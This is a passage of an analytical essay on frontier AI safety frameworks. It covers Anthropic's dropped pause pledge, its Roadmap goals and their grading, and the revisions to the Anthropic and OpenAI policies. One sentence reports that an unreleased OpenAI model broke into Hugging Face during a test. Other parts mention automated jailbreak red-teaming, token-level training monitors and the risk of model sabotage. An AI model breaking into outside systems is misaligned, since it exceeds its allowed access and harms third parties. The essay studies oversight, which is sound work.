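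Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a looser condition. The company describes some of its measures as recommendations for the industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Meta's 2025 framework instead builds the comparison with other developers into its thresholds. A model reaches the critical level only if it would *uniquely* enable one of the catastrophes Meta lists. If another company's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's might never reach the threshold, and Meta would not need an exception.

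### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while the rest went ahead with weak protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

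In its announcement, Anthropic also doubts that a pause would help because its test results are too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. In biology, it supported a long laboratory trial because quick tests were inconclusive, but the trial's results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

The other reason is that any company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security able to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

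RAND's finding concerns SL5, its highest standard. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security at the top research threshold, and Anthropic had warned that more might be needed. Williams and Freund equate ASL-4 security with RAND's lower SL4. The finding therefore shows that the policy could eventually have required something impossible, but not that its stated minimum was impossible to meet.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, was more concerned with the old requirements' effects inside the company. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in the time available without pausing, potentially for years. Staff who planned for the higher levels could try measures that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements did not apply soon. Karnofsky also worried that the focus on protecting weights had drawn effort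 away from duller improvements that would have made the company more secure in general.

Karnofsky had also felt the perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop alone. He did not think this incentive had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

This testimony comes from the person most responsible for the new policy, and nobody outside the company can easily check it. It fits the fact that Anthropic declared its research threshold reached within nine months of removing the automatic penalty. But its models had also become much more capable by then, so the declaration is weak evidence that the old penalty had been discouraging honest findings.

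Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. They think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation, since only rules that bind everyone would solve the problem. They suggest the company could also have promised more without risking its competitive position, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

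### Broken promises and red lines

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He thinks a company that makes a commitment, benefits from it and then withdraws it should lose some trust, even if withdrawing it was right. He does not think Anthropic should have kept a bad policy merely because it had promised to, and he credits it for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

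How much trust Anthropic should lose depends on what it had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also reproduces an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

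Hubinger later said in his defence that he had only described where the policy set its limits, and had never said that they could not change. That is a fair reading of his words taken alone. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and describing the limits does not fully answer that question when the company can change them.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. He wrote that many staff had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, though he points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

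Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, objected more generally that commitments are meant to be reliable when circumstances are unfavourable, and that Anthropic had withdrawn this one because circumstances had become unfavourable. He added that the company's staff had used the commitment to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

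Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but disagreed about regulation. He saw the voluntary policy as a trial, meant to show whether such rules worked before anyone made them law. Precise thresholds turned out to be very hard to set years in advance, and it was better to learn that from a company's policy than from a statute. This is a reasonable defence, but people who had heard that the commitment was firm would not have known it was a trial.

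A separate objection is that Anthropic no longer has any red lines, points at which it would stop regardless of what others did. Mowshowitz thinks the company will now go ahead unless a model is obviously disastrous, and that it can nearly always excuse itself by pointing to someone worse. He also writes that it is willing to cross dangerous thresholds first. That is slightly overstated, because Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, but it is accurate if the lead is small or uncertain.

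Chris Painter of METR was worried about a gradual version of the same thing. Without a fixed point at which development stops, danger might build up without ever setting off an alarm.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to such criticism by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing at least as well. Mowshowitz argued that the correct word was "intending", not "committed", because Anthropic had just shown that it would withdraw a commitment when it changed its mind.

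Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. He thought the new promises still had some weight because they gave outsiders more to verify. In a second post, Mowshowitz judges Version 3.0 as a new document and describes flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

Much of this dispute is about accountability, and people disagree less about the pause pledge itself than the tone suggests. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was negative, came to prefer an honest withdrawal to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would do harm, or kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when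 it was not.

The critics have a better case about incentives. Mowshowitz points out that public anger enforced the old policy. Karnofsky saw people's strong attachment to the commitments as a problem because it made bad ones hard to change, but that attachment also discouraged Anthropic from breaking good ones. He hopes that embarrassment over missed goals will still push staff to meet them. That seems plausible for ordinary projects, but much less so for a decision that could make the company lose its position. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

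### An illustration with two developers

A simple example shows when pausing alone is worth the risk. The numbers are invented. A developer is deciding whether to pause, and its only rival may or may not follow. If both pause, the result is worth 10 to the developer, counting safety as well as money. If it pauses alone, it loses 6. If it carries on, it gains and loses nothing. Call the chance that the rival matches the pause *p*. The expected value of pausing is then:

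10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 6

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 6/16, or 37.5%. The developer should expect to lose 1.2 by pausing if *p* is 30%, and to gain 1.2 if it is 45%.

People who favour a unilateral pause often argue that it would improve the odds of others joining by showing governments and competitors that the danger was serious. If it raised *p* from 30% to 45%, pausing would become worthwhile. Karnofsky expects the opposite at present, because he thinks a pause at Anthropic would look alarmist and some companies close behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity. In the example, a rival that valued a joint pause at 10 would still not join if it could gain more than 10 by racing ahead. The chance of a match would then be close to zero, and the developer's expected loss would be nearly the full 6.

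Suppose now that the developer promises to pause if it has strong evidence that the rival will pause too, and that "strong evidence" means being at least 90% sure. (Anthropic gives no figure.) The developer starts out 50% sure. The rival can announce that it would match a pause, but it might be insincere. A sincere rival would make the announcement nine times in ten, and an insincere one six times in ten.

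If the rival makes the announcement, the developer's confidence rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If the rival says nothing, it falls to 20%. Both are well below 90%, so the promise doesn't trigger in either case. Yet at 60% a pause has an expected value of 3.6, so the developer can keep its promise and still pass up a pause that it should expect to be worthwhile.

More rivals make this worse. To be 90% sure that three independent rivals would all match a pause, the developer would have to be about 96.5% sure of each. If every company makes the same conditional promise, each can keep its promise without pausing while it waits for evidence about the others.

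The scenarios in Appendix A mostly concern competitors' models and safeguards rather than their willingness to pause, but they have the same weakness. Anthropic admits there that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. For instance, to establish that it has a clear lead, it would need to know what competitors have built but not yet released, and companies have said little about this. When Anthropic described the gap between its own internal and public models, Charles Foster, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that to his knowledge no frontier developer had explicitly done so before.

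Anthropic could reverse the default and promise to pause unless it had strong evidence that competitors would *not* follow. Karnofsky rejects a similar idea, a promise to pause whenever evidence about competitors' safeguards is missing, because it could force the company into a very damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea. The example partly supports him. If the true chance that competitors would follow were 20%, pausing would have an expected value of −2.8, but a developer that knew too little to rule out that they would follow would still have to pause.

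Better evidence would help under either default. Suppose an independent inspector could examine the rival's plans and safeguards, and would approve 90% of sincere rivals and 10% of insincere ones. Approval would raise the developer's confidence that the rival is sincere from 50% to 90%, enough to trigger the conditional promise. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were good enough.

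## Roadmaps: public goals a company may miss or change

Unlike Anthropic's duty to delay a dangerous model, most goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap don't depend on what competitors do, because Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve by itself. It is free to miss them. By October 2026 it had closed five of the eight goals it set in February, which gives outsiders a short record of how it treats these non-binding goals.

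### What the policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to keep a Roadmap and report on it. The goals must be "ambitious but achievable", and Anthropic must replace them as it achieves them. It must publish the Roadmap, with redactions, and keep old versions available. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text. Anthropic must also discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports. These rules have not changed since Version 3.0.

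Missing a date does not halt any work, but Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" that makes people do work they might otherwise put off. Many of the goals need several departments to cooperate, and the company admits in the policy that this can require sacrifices and conflict with commercial priorities. Once the company has announced a goal publicly, a manager who wants to move engineers to other work has more people to persuade. On its Roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) says that the old policy acted as a forcing function for its ASL-3 protections.

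The old policy carried a stronger threat than the Roadmap, because Anthropic might have had to stop training if it fell short. Karnofsky thinks the pressure came mainly from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, rather than from this threat. Missing a Roadmap goal can still annoy those leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He also thinks people achieve more with realistic targets, much as a runner may go faster chasing a personal record than a world record. But he said that whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments was an open question that staff had debated.

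Anthropic can also change the goals. It promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. That leaves it free to lower a goal because its priorities have changed or the work now seems less useful. Outsiders will struggle to distinguish these reasons from an inability to achieve the goal. If a company moves half a team to another project and the team then misses its deadline, the company could truthfully blame either a change of priorities or a failure to execute.

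### Earlier plans and other developers

In October 2024, alongside Version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic had already published "non-binding descriptions" of the safeguards it intended to build for ASL-3. It planned four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers (AI models that screen prompts and answers as they appear), slower and more detailed monitoring of answers, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks. A separate list had seventeen security measures, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

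The 2024 plans had no deadlines, and Anthropic could swap one measure for another, but it would still have to meet the ASL-3 standard once a model reached the matching threshold. The Roadmap gives dates, but Anthropic's policy does not require the company to achieve the results.

Williams and Freund presented the Roadmap as a new feature of Version 3.0 and hoped other companies would adopt the idea. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or anyone else has published a comparable list of dated safety goals. The Seoul promise to publish a framework had a deadline that anyone could check, but it covered only one task. OpenAI's aspiration on safety documents for training runs describes a general practice, not specific tasks.

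### The eight goals of February 2026

Anthropic set its eight goals on 19 February 2026, and three follow-up goals grew out of them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has finished or changed, so readers can compare each outcome with the original goal. The three goals that remain open have the same dates now as in the May version of the Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) and in Mowshowitz's list of the original goals.

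The count below relies on Anthropic's own reports of what it did. A goal is "met" if the company reports finishing it by the target date, and "met late" if the earliest completion date it gives is after the target. It is "narrowed" if Anthropic says it finished the goal but neglected part of what it had described. It is "dropped" if Anthropic removed the goal, or decided not to set it, without claiming to have achieved it. All other goals are "pending".

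| Goal | Target | Later edits | Position on 19 October 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March | Met |
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two projects under way by 2 April | Met late |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared complete on 8 July | Met late |
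| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Looser rule for updating the public text, 10 July | Retired on 19 October | Dropped |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as paid outsiders | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October | Met |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Date unchanged | Open | Pending |
| Move towards "eyes on everything" in AI development | 1 January 2027 | Date unchanged | Open | Pending |
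| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added, 19 October | Open | Pending |
| *Follow-up:* study a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September on 5 May | Finished on 30 September, with little on physical security | Narrowed |
| *Follow-up:* build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | New name for the technique | Finished on 30 September | Met |
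| *Follow-up:* set a new goal on data retention | 11 May 2026 | None | Anthropic announced on 5 May that it would not | Dropped |

Anthropic met two of its original eight roadmap goals on time and two late, dropped one, and had three pending. Including the follow-up goals, it met three on time and two late, narrowed one, dropped two, and had three pending.

The company may have met the policy goal and launched the security projects on time. It says only that it had done each "by" a date shortly after the deadline, which may be when it announced them. If both were on time, it met five of the eleven goals on time.

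### Goals that Anthropic says it completed

The clearest success is in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties it had offered to outsiders between April and September. The comparison covered eight bounty questions for each of three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

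In February Anthropic had called this a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict, so finishing early is an achievement. But the score makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is. Each question appears three times, so the 24 results are not independent. The reported comparison also leaves out chemical weapons, which the original goal covered. The best submission on each question is only one measure of what hundreds of people can do, since together they might find a wider variety of jailbreaks. Anthropic judged its own findings more substantial overall, but had not yet published a detailed account when it removed the goal.

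The two moonshot projects, meant to explore unusually ambitious kinds of security, had mixed results. In one, Anthropic planned to simulate its main work under extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and equally strict physical protections. The first phase was to list the necessary components and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timing. Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that the people involved could work on the broader security goal, which it expected to do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two.

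By October Anthropic had made the inventory. It had also gone beyond the first phase by building prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down. But it did not focus on physical security, "in favor of other work". A lenient grader could still call the goal met, because the physical protections belonged to the wider project and not specifically to the first phase. Some of the missing work may also have moved to Anthropic's broader goal, to which it added the physical security of data centres on the same day.

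The other project was a method for signing a model's outputs so that the company can check which weights produced them. This would make it harder for an attacker to alter a model secretly after training. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems. While developing it, the company began signing all the model output that passes through its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company replaced the name "provable inference" with "inference verification" because it thought the old name implied a narrower approach than it needed.

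For the policy goal, Anthropic had promised ambitious proposals for managing AI risk across the industry, with requirements that would grow stricter as the risk increased. In July it announced that its Advanced AI Framework met this goal. It then took more than three months to set two replacement goals. One, due on 15 December 2026, is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The other, due a month later, is about controlling the pace of AI development.

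The second goal partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that none of Anthropic's planned responses to automated research dealt with the central danger, a very rapid gain in capabilities. However, Anthropic can also meet this goal by publicly explaining why it decided not to make a proposal.

### Goals that it dropped

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In the summary of its February goal, it said it would analyse this problem and set new Roadmap goals based on the analysis, but in the details it allowed itself to announce instead that it would set none. It finished the report three days early and announced that it would set no new goals. By then it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and it thought other internal processes would put enough pressure on the staff. That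 may be right, but without a new goal, outsiders have no date by which to judge the project.

A larger goal concerned Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public account of the character and principles it wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the public text up to date and to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against that text. It also promised to assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

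Anthropic loosened its promise to publish updates to its Constitution in July. It originally had 90 days from a relevant internal update to publish the new text. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on that text, whether internally or publicly. If it rewrote the Constitution on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 June, its deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. Anthropic described the edit as a clarification. The change is reasonable, because a draft that no deployed model was trained on affects few people, but it lets the company wait longer to publish.

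In October Anthropic reported that it had done much of what it promised. The public text was current, alignment with the Constitution was a core measure in its automated assessments, and evidence from interpretability appeared in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It also reported testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. In February it had been highly confident about the parts of the assessment that did not involve interpretability and moderately confident about those that did. The shortfall seems to have been in the parts it was highly confident about, although it had warned at the time that this testing needed more work.

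Anthropic dropped the routine check of training data after trying it and finding nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching. A more recent run on a sample of data also flagged nothing.

If the check works, a clean result is a good reason to spend the effort elsewhere. But the goal covered only inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so a clean result could mean that the data was fine or that Claude had missed the problems. Anthropic could help settle this by planting violations in the data and counting how many the check found. It doesn't mention such a test in its account of the decision.

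Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date and did not describe it as missed, saying it wanted to think about which goals were most effective for alignment. It still plans to follow the 90-day rule. Alignment is one of the Roadmap's four areas, but it has had no dated goal of its own since 19 October. The closest goal is "eyes on everything", which includes watching for worrying behaviour by AI systems inside the company.

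Anthropic did not say in any of these cases that it had lowered a goal because it could not execute it, so by its own account it has kept the promise about revisions. Each explanation is plausible, but they all rest on judgements about priorities or usefulness that only people inside the company can properly assess.

### Who grades the goals

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They propose a minimum level of staffing or investment, which would have been useful in May, when Anthropic postponed the security study by moving resources away from it. Employees are better able than the public to challenge a grade because they can read the full Roadmap.

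Outsiders can check some goals much more easily than others. Anyone can read the policy proposals, though people will disagree about whether they are ambitious. Anyone can also see when Anthropic last updated the public Constitution, but not whether it is already using a newer one. Independent researchers could verify the red-teaming result if Anthropic let them compare the bounty submissions with its own system's findings. The data-retention report and the security prototypes are internal, so the public has to rely on the company's word or on people the company gives access to.

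The archive's labels also need careful reading. Anthropic marks both the data-retention goal and the moonshot projects as "Completed", and discloses only in the notes that no new retention goal followed and that it put little work into physical security. Still, Anthropic published those notes and the original wording, and outsiders could not have made most of the comparisons above without them.

A company that picks its own goals and grades itself has a reason to pick easy ones. Two of the February goals look easy. They were due within six weeks, Anthropic was highly confident of meeting both, and they required it only to write a report and start at least one project. These two make up half of the original goals it has achieved. The data-retention follow-up and the new goal on the pace of development are also hard to fail, since Anthropic can satisfy either by explaining why it chose to do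 nothing further.

Anthropic wanted targets that staff believed they could reach, so some easy goals are to be expected. Karnofsky thought the old ASL-4 requirements had motivated people badly because staff did not believe they could meet them. But Anthropic applied a stricter standard when it declined to set the new retention goal, arguing that a date would not help if other processes were already driving the work. By that standard, a report that Anthropic was highly confident of finishing in six weeks hardly needed a public deadline either.

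The three pending goals are more demanding. The first is a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement by looking for patterns across many users. Anthropic will start with possible cyber attacks on some of its products. The second is a central record of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The third is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

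Even so, the Roadmap goal is only to move towards an "eyes on everything" state, whereas Anthropic says in its policy that it will "achieve" one. The company could make modest progress by January and reasonably say it had met the goal.

### When the research threshold arrived early

Anthropic thought its models might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have accomplished most of the Roadmap's goals by then. In fact, it declared that it had reached its research threshold on 10 November 2026.

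The Roadmap names six goals in connection with that point. Three weeks before the declaration, Anthropic had completed three of them: the moonshot projects, the red-teaming and the policy proposals. Automated attack investigations and "eyes on everything" were still open, and it had retired the Constitution goal. Anthropic was therefore one goal short of completing most of them, which it had said it expected to do but had not promised. The unfinished "eyes on everything" goal is the more serious gap, because good records of AI development become more important once models do much of the research and could interfere with it unnoticed.

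Retiring the goal also affects the policy itself, which still lists systematic alignment assessments among Anthropic's plans for models past the research threshold. That list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the Roadmap contained the details of this one. Anthropic had said there that it would audit any significantly more capable model before releasing it, and certain internal models within a reasonable time of deploying them. It retired those details 22 days before it declared that the threshold had been reached. Anthropic says the assessments remain part of its work, but no current Roadmap goal specifies which models they must cover or when.

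## Revision rules: who can change a commitment, and how fast

Anthropic can retire a Roadmap goal just by announcing the change. It needs a board vote to change the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it revised the policy eight times in less than three years. A pause clause offers less protection if the company can easily delete it.

### Who has to agree

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy keeps the amendment procedure of Version 2.2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, even if the Trust objects.

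The Trust has gained other powers since the February 2026 rewrite. In Version 3.2, from April, Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. None of these powers covers the policy itself, so the Trust could not stop the board from deleting the clause that lets it approve reviewers.

The Trust also has some indirect influence, because Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of the board over time. If it strongly opposed a revision, it could in principle choose different directors, but that would be a slow and drastic way to protect a single commitment. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement.

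Version 3.4 lets Anthropic publish a new text on the day it takes effect, instead of beforehand. This makes little practical difference, because neither rule sets a minimum notice period and publishing an hour earlier would have met the old one. The changelog doesn't specifically mention this loosening. Anthropic announced Version 3.0, which ended the pause pledge, on the day it took effect.

Changes to OpenAI's framework presumably go through the people who decide on safeguards: the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is responsible for oversight. None represents an outside body.

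OpenAI gave the public some warning of its 2025 revision. In an update for that February's AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it planned to publish a new version later in the year, with refinements to its risk thresholds and safeguards. The new version came out 67 days later. But OpenAI had not specified the changes in the February update, so its readers could not have objected to particular ones.

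It is unclear who must approve changes to the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks, or whether any outsider can veto a change. All three companies promised in the Seoul commitments to explain changes publicly, but they do not have to do so in advance or persuade anyone.

### Anthropic's eight revisions

The table classifies the main changes by their effect on Anthropic's obligations. A change is stricter if it adds a duty or extends one to more cases, and looser if it removes or narrows a duty, though a looser rule may still be a better one. The last column lists changes that mostly clarify the text or are stricter in some ways and looser in others.

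| Version | Stricter | Looser | Clarifying or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Six months between full rounds of testing instead of three; self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Safeguard standards describe results instead of specific controls; a case for safety replaces tests fixed in advance |
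| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports, a Roadmap and some outside reviews | No general pause pledge; fewer fixed safeguards for future models | None |
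| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | Research threshold redefined; freedom to pause made explicit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | New powers for the Trust | None | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | None | None | Threshold for new weapons requires less damage but more ability; revised rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Research threshold harder to reach; fewer staff must receive unredacted reports; reports can omit the latest 30 days | Outside reviewers can divide a report between them |

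Of the eight revisions, five loosened something and five made something stricter, with some doing both. Most of the stricter rules concern what Anthropic must report and who reviews it, while the looser ones more often concern the safeguards it must have or the point at which it must act. The thresholds added in 2024 and 2025 were exceptions to this pattern, but Version 3.0 weakened them considerably by turning most of the safeguards for future models into recommendations for the industry.

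Anthropic has also been revising the policy faster. The first version lasted almost thirteen months, but the four revisions after Version 3.0 all came within 134 days.

Anthropic's summaries of its revisions do not always make clear whether a change strengthens or weakens its commitments. On its updates page, Anthropic describes Version 2.1 as making "minor updates" to clarify when models would need stronger safeguards. Only in the changelog does it disclose that it also dropped a commitment to define its tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The commitment was meant to make Anthropic define the next level before its models came close to it. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is sensible, but it lets the company reach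 one level before deciding how to test for the next.

Version 2.2 changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the control of a very capable government, from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

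The company gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required the standard. For the weapons threshold, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without its protections. It thought a jailbreak that worked on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For the automated research threshold, the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not involve theft.

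The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. The small number of capable employees is not very reassuring, because a single employee could steal the weights and post them online, giving everyone an unprotected model. The argument about research is better, but if it holds, it is unclear why that threshold ever required a standard built around theft.

Anthropic's reasons for the July 2026 changes are more ordinary. It used to have to give unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must give them to at least 200 people, a change it attributed to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the evidence. Everyone else with regular clearance still gets a version with minimal redactions. A report can also now describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier, because Anthropic wanted time to write a thorough report without having to add last-minute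 developments. Anthropic must now disclose redactions too, which it says its previous report already did.

### OpenAI's revision of 2025 and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI loosened its rule on releasing risky models in its April 2025 revision. The company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). After the revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

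The first of these changes was smaller than the labels suggest. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after it had added safeguards, so a model with a dangerous ability could still count as medium. The 2025 levels describe the ability itself. Both frameworks allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model if it thought the safeguards were good enough. But the 2023 framework specified a level that the protected model had to reach, while the 2025 one has only the looser "sufficiently minimize" standard.

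OpenAI also stopped assessing the risk of manipulation under the framework. Fortune reported that the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations. These measures apply only after a model is released, so they cannot prevent its release.

OpenAI also made its framework stricter by introducing Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews them with the capabilities reports before making a recommendation. As at Anthropic, the changes required the company to document more and gave it more discretion over its decisions.

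On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), attributes the decision to the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and to a test during which one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

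Without waiting for the new text, OpenAI required its most capable training runs to use a monitoring system that examines every token, or fragment of text, and is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. The requirement is stricter than anything in the framework about monitoring during training, but unless OpenAI adds it to the framework, the company can drop it without an amendment.

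OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December, three and a half months after announcing it. On 1 September it was still using the April 2025 text to classify Astra. At the end of that month it described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, including an update to its rules for model behavior, but no new Preparedness Framework.

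A framework can change too slowly as well as too easily. OpenAI had not yet updated its framework when Astra reached Critical, so the company had to decide which safeguards were sufficient for its most dangerous category without a published standard.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI says it will keep developing the separate Preparedness Framework to cover its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can withdraw those extra practices more freely than the ones the law requires.

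### The cost of keeping a promise and the cost of rewriting it

A pause clause barely restricts a company while its models are well below the threshold. When a model crosses it, the people who would have to stop work also have the power to change the clause.

A rough calculation shows how this weakens a promise. Suppose a pause would last *T* months and cost the company *c* a month, while rewriting the clause would cost *r* once, through lost trust, departing staff and attention from regulators. A company that considered only these costs would keep its promise if:

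*cT* < *r*, or *T* < *r*/*c*

If rewriting the clause would cost the company $1 billion and pausing would cost $250 million a month (both numbers are invented), the company would accept a pause of up to four months. If it grew until a pause cost $2 billion a month, it would accept only about two weeks. The same wording would then hold the company to a much shorter pause, just when its models were probably becoming more dangerous. A bigger company might also suffer a bigger scandal for rewriting the clause, but the cost of the scandal would have to grow as fast as the cost of pausing to keep the company willing to pause for as long.

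Companies care about more than money, and Anthropic's staff may well have believed its argument against pausing unilaterally. But outsiders can't easily tell a sincere change of mind from a convenient one, since both tend to come when a rule is about to hurt the business.

The timing of Version 2.2 looks suspicious for this reason, but an honest company could also have changed the footnote eight days before the standard applied. People often notice a rule's mistakes only when they are about to have to follow it. The quality of the company's reasons is better evidence of its motives than the date, and that quality was mixed.

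A revision can also affect other companies. Williams and Freund worry that developers will use Version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them. OpenAI's new text will be an early test of whether this happens.

### When the old rule was wrong

The best argument for letting companies revise their commitments is that the early ones contained mistakes. One was the self-replication threshold that Anthropic dropped in October 2024. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers, and had since concluded that self-replication at the level it had chosen did not call for ASL-3 protections. If the threshold had been permanent, Anthropic might have had to stop work to build protections it no longer thought necessary.

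Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy also extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing to six months. The first policy had set it at three months, and Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

Critics could use the same example, because Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed. In the update that announced the longer interval, the company admitted finishing its latest round of tests three days late. It said the delay had let staff draw out the models' capabilities better, which may be true. But a three-day overrun would not by itself justify three extra months, so the case for the change rests on Anthropic's judgement that rushed tests were worse, and outsiders were poorly placed to check that.

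Rigid wording can also make an improvement look like a violation. Anthropic's first policy listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. The company replaced them with tasks it considered better, then realised that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment before the change.

These examples justify changing rules about methods more than changing the promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic learned that its tests were too frequent and that one of its thresholds was in the wrong place. It could correct both without dropping the promise, and it did so from 2024 until the rewrite. The argument for abandoning the promise was about competitors, not mistakes in the early text.

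### Notice, vetoes and rules for later models

A notice period would require the company to publish a change some time before it takes effect and to follow the old rule in the meantime. In the calculation above, a notice period of *n* months makes the company bear *n* months of the pause before it can escape the rest, so it would keep its promise if:

*T* < *n* + *r*/*c*

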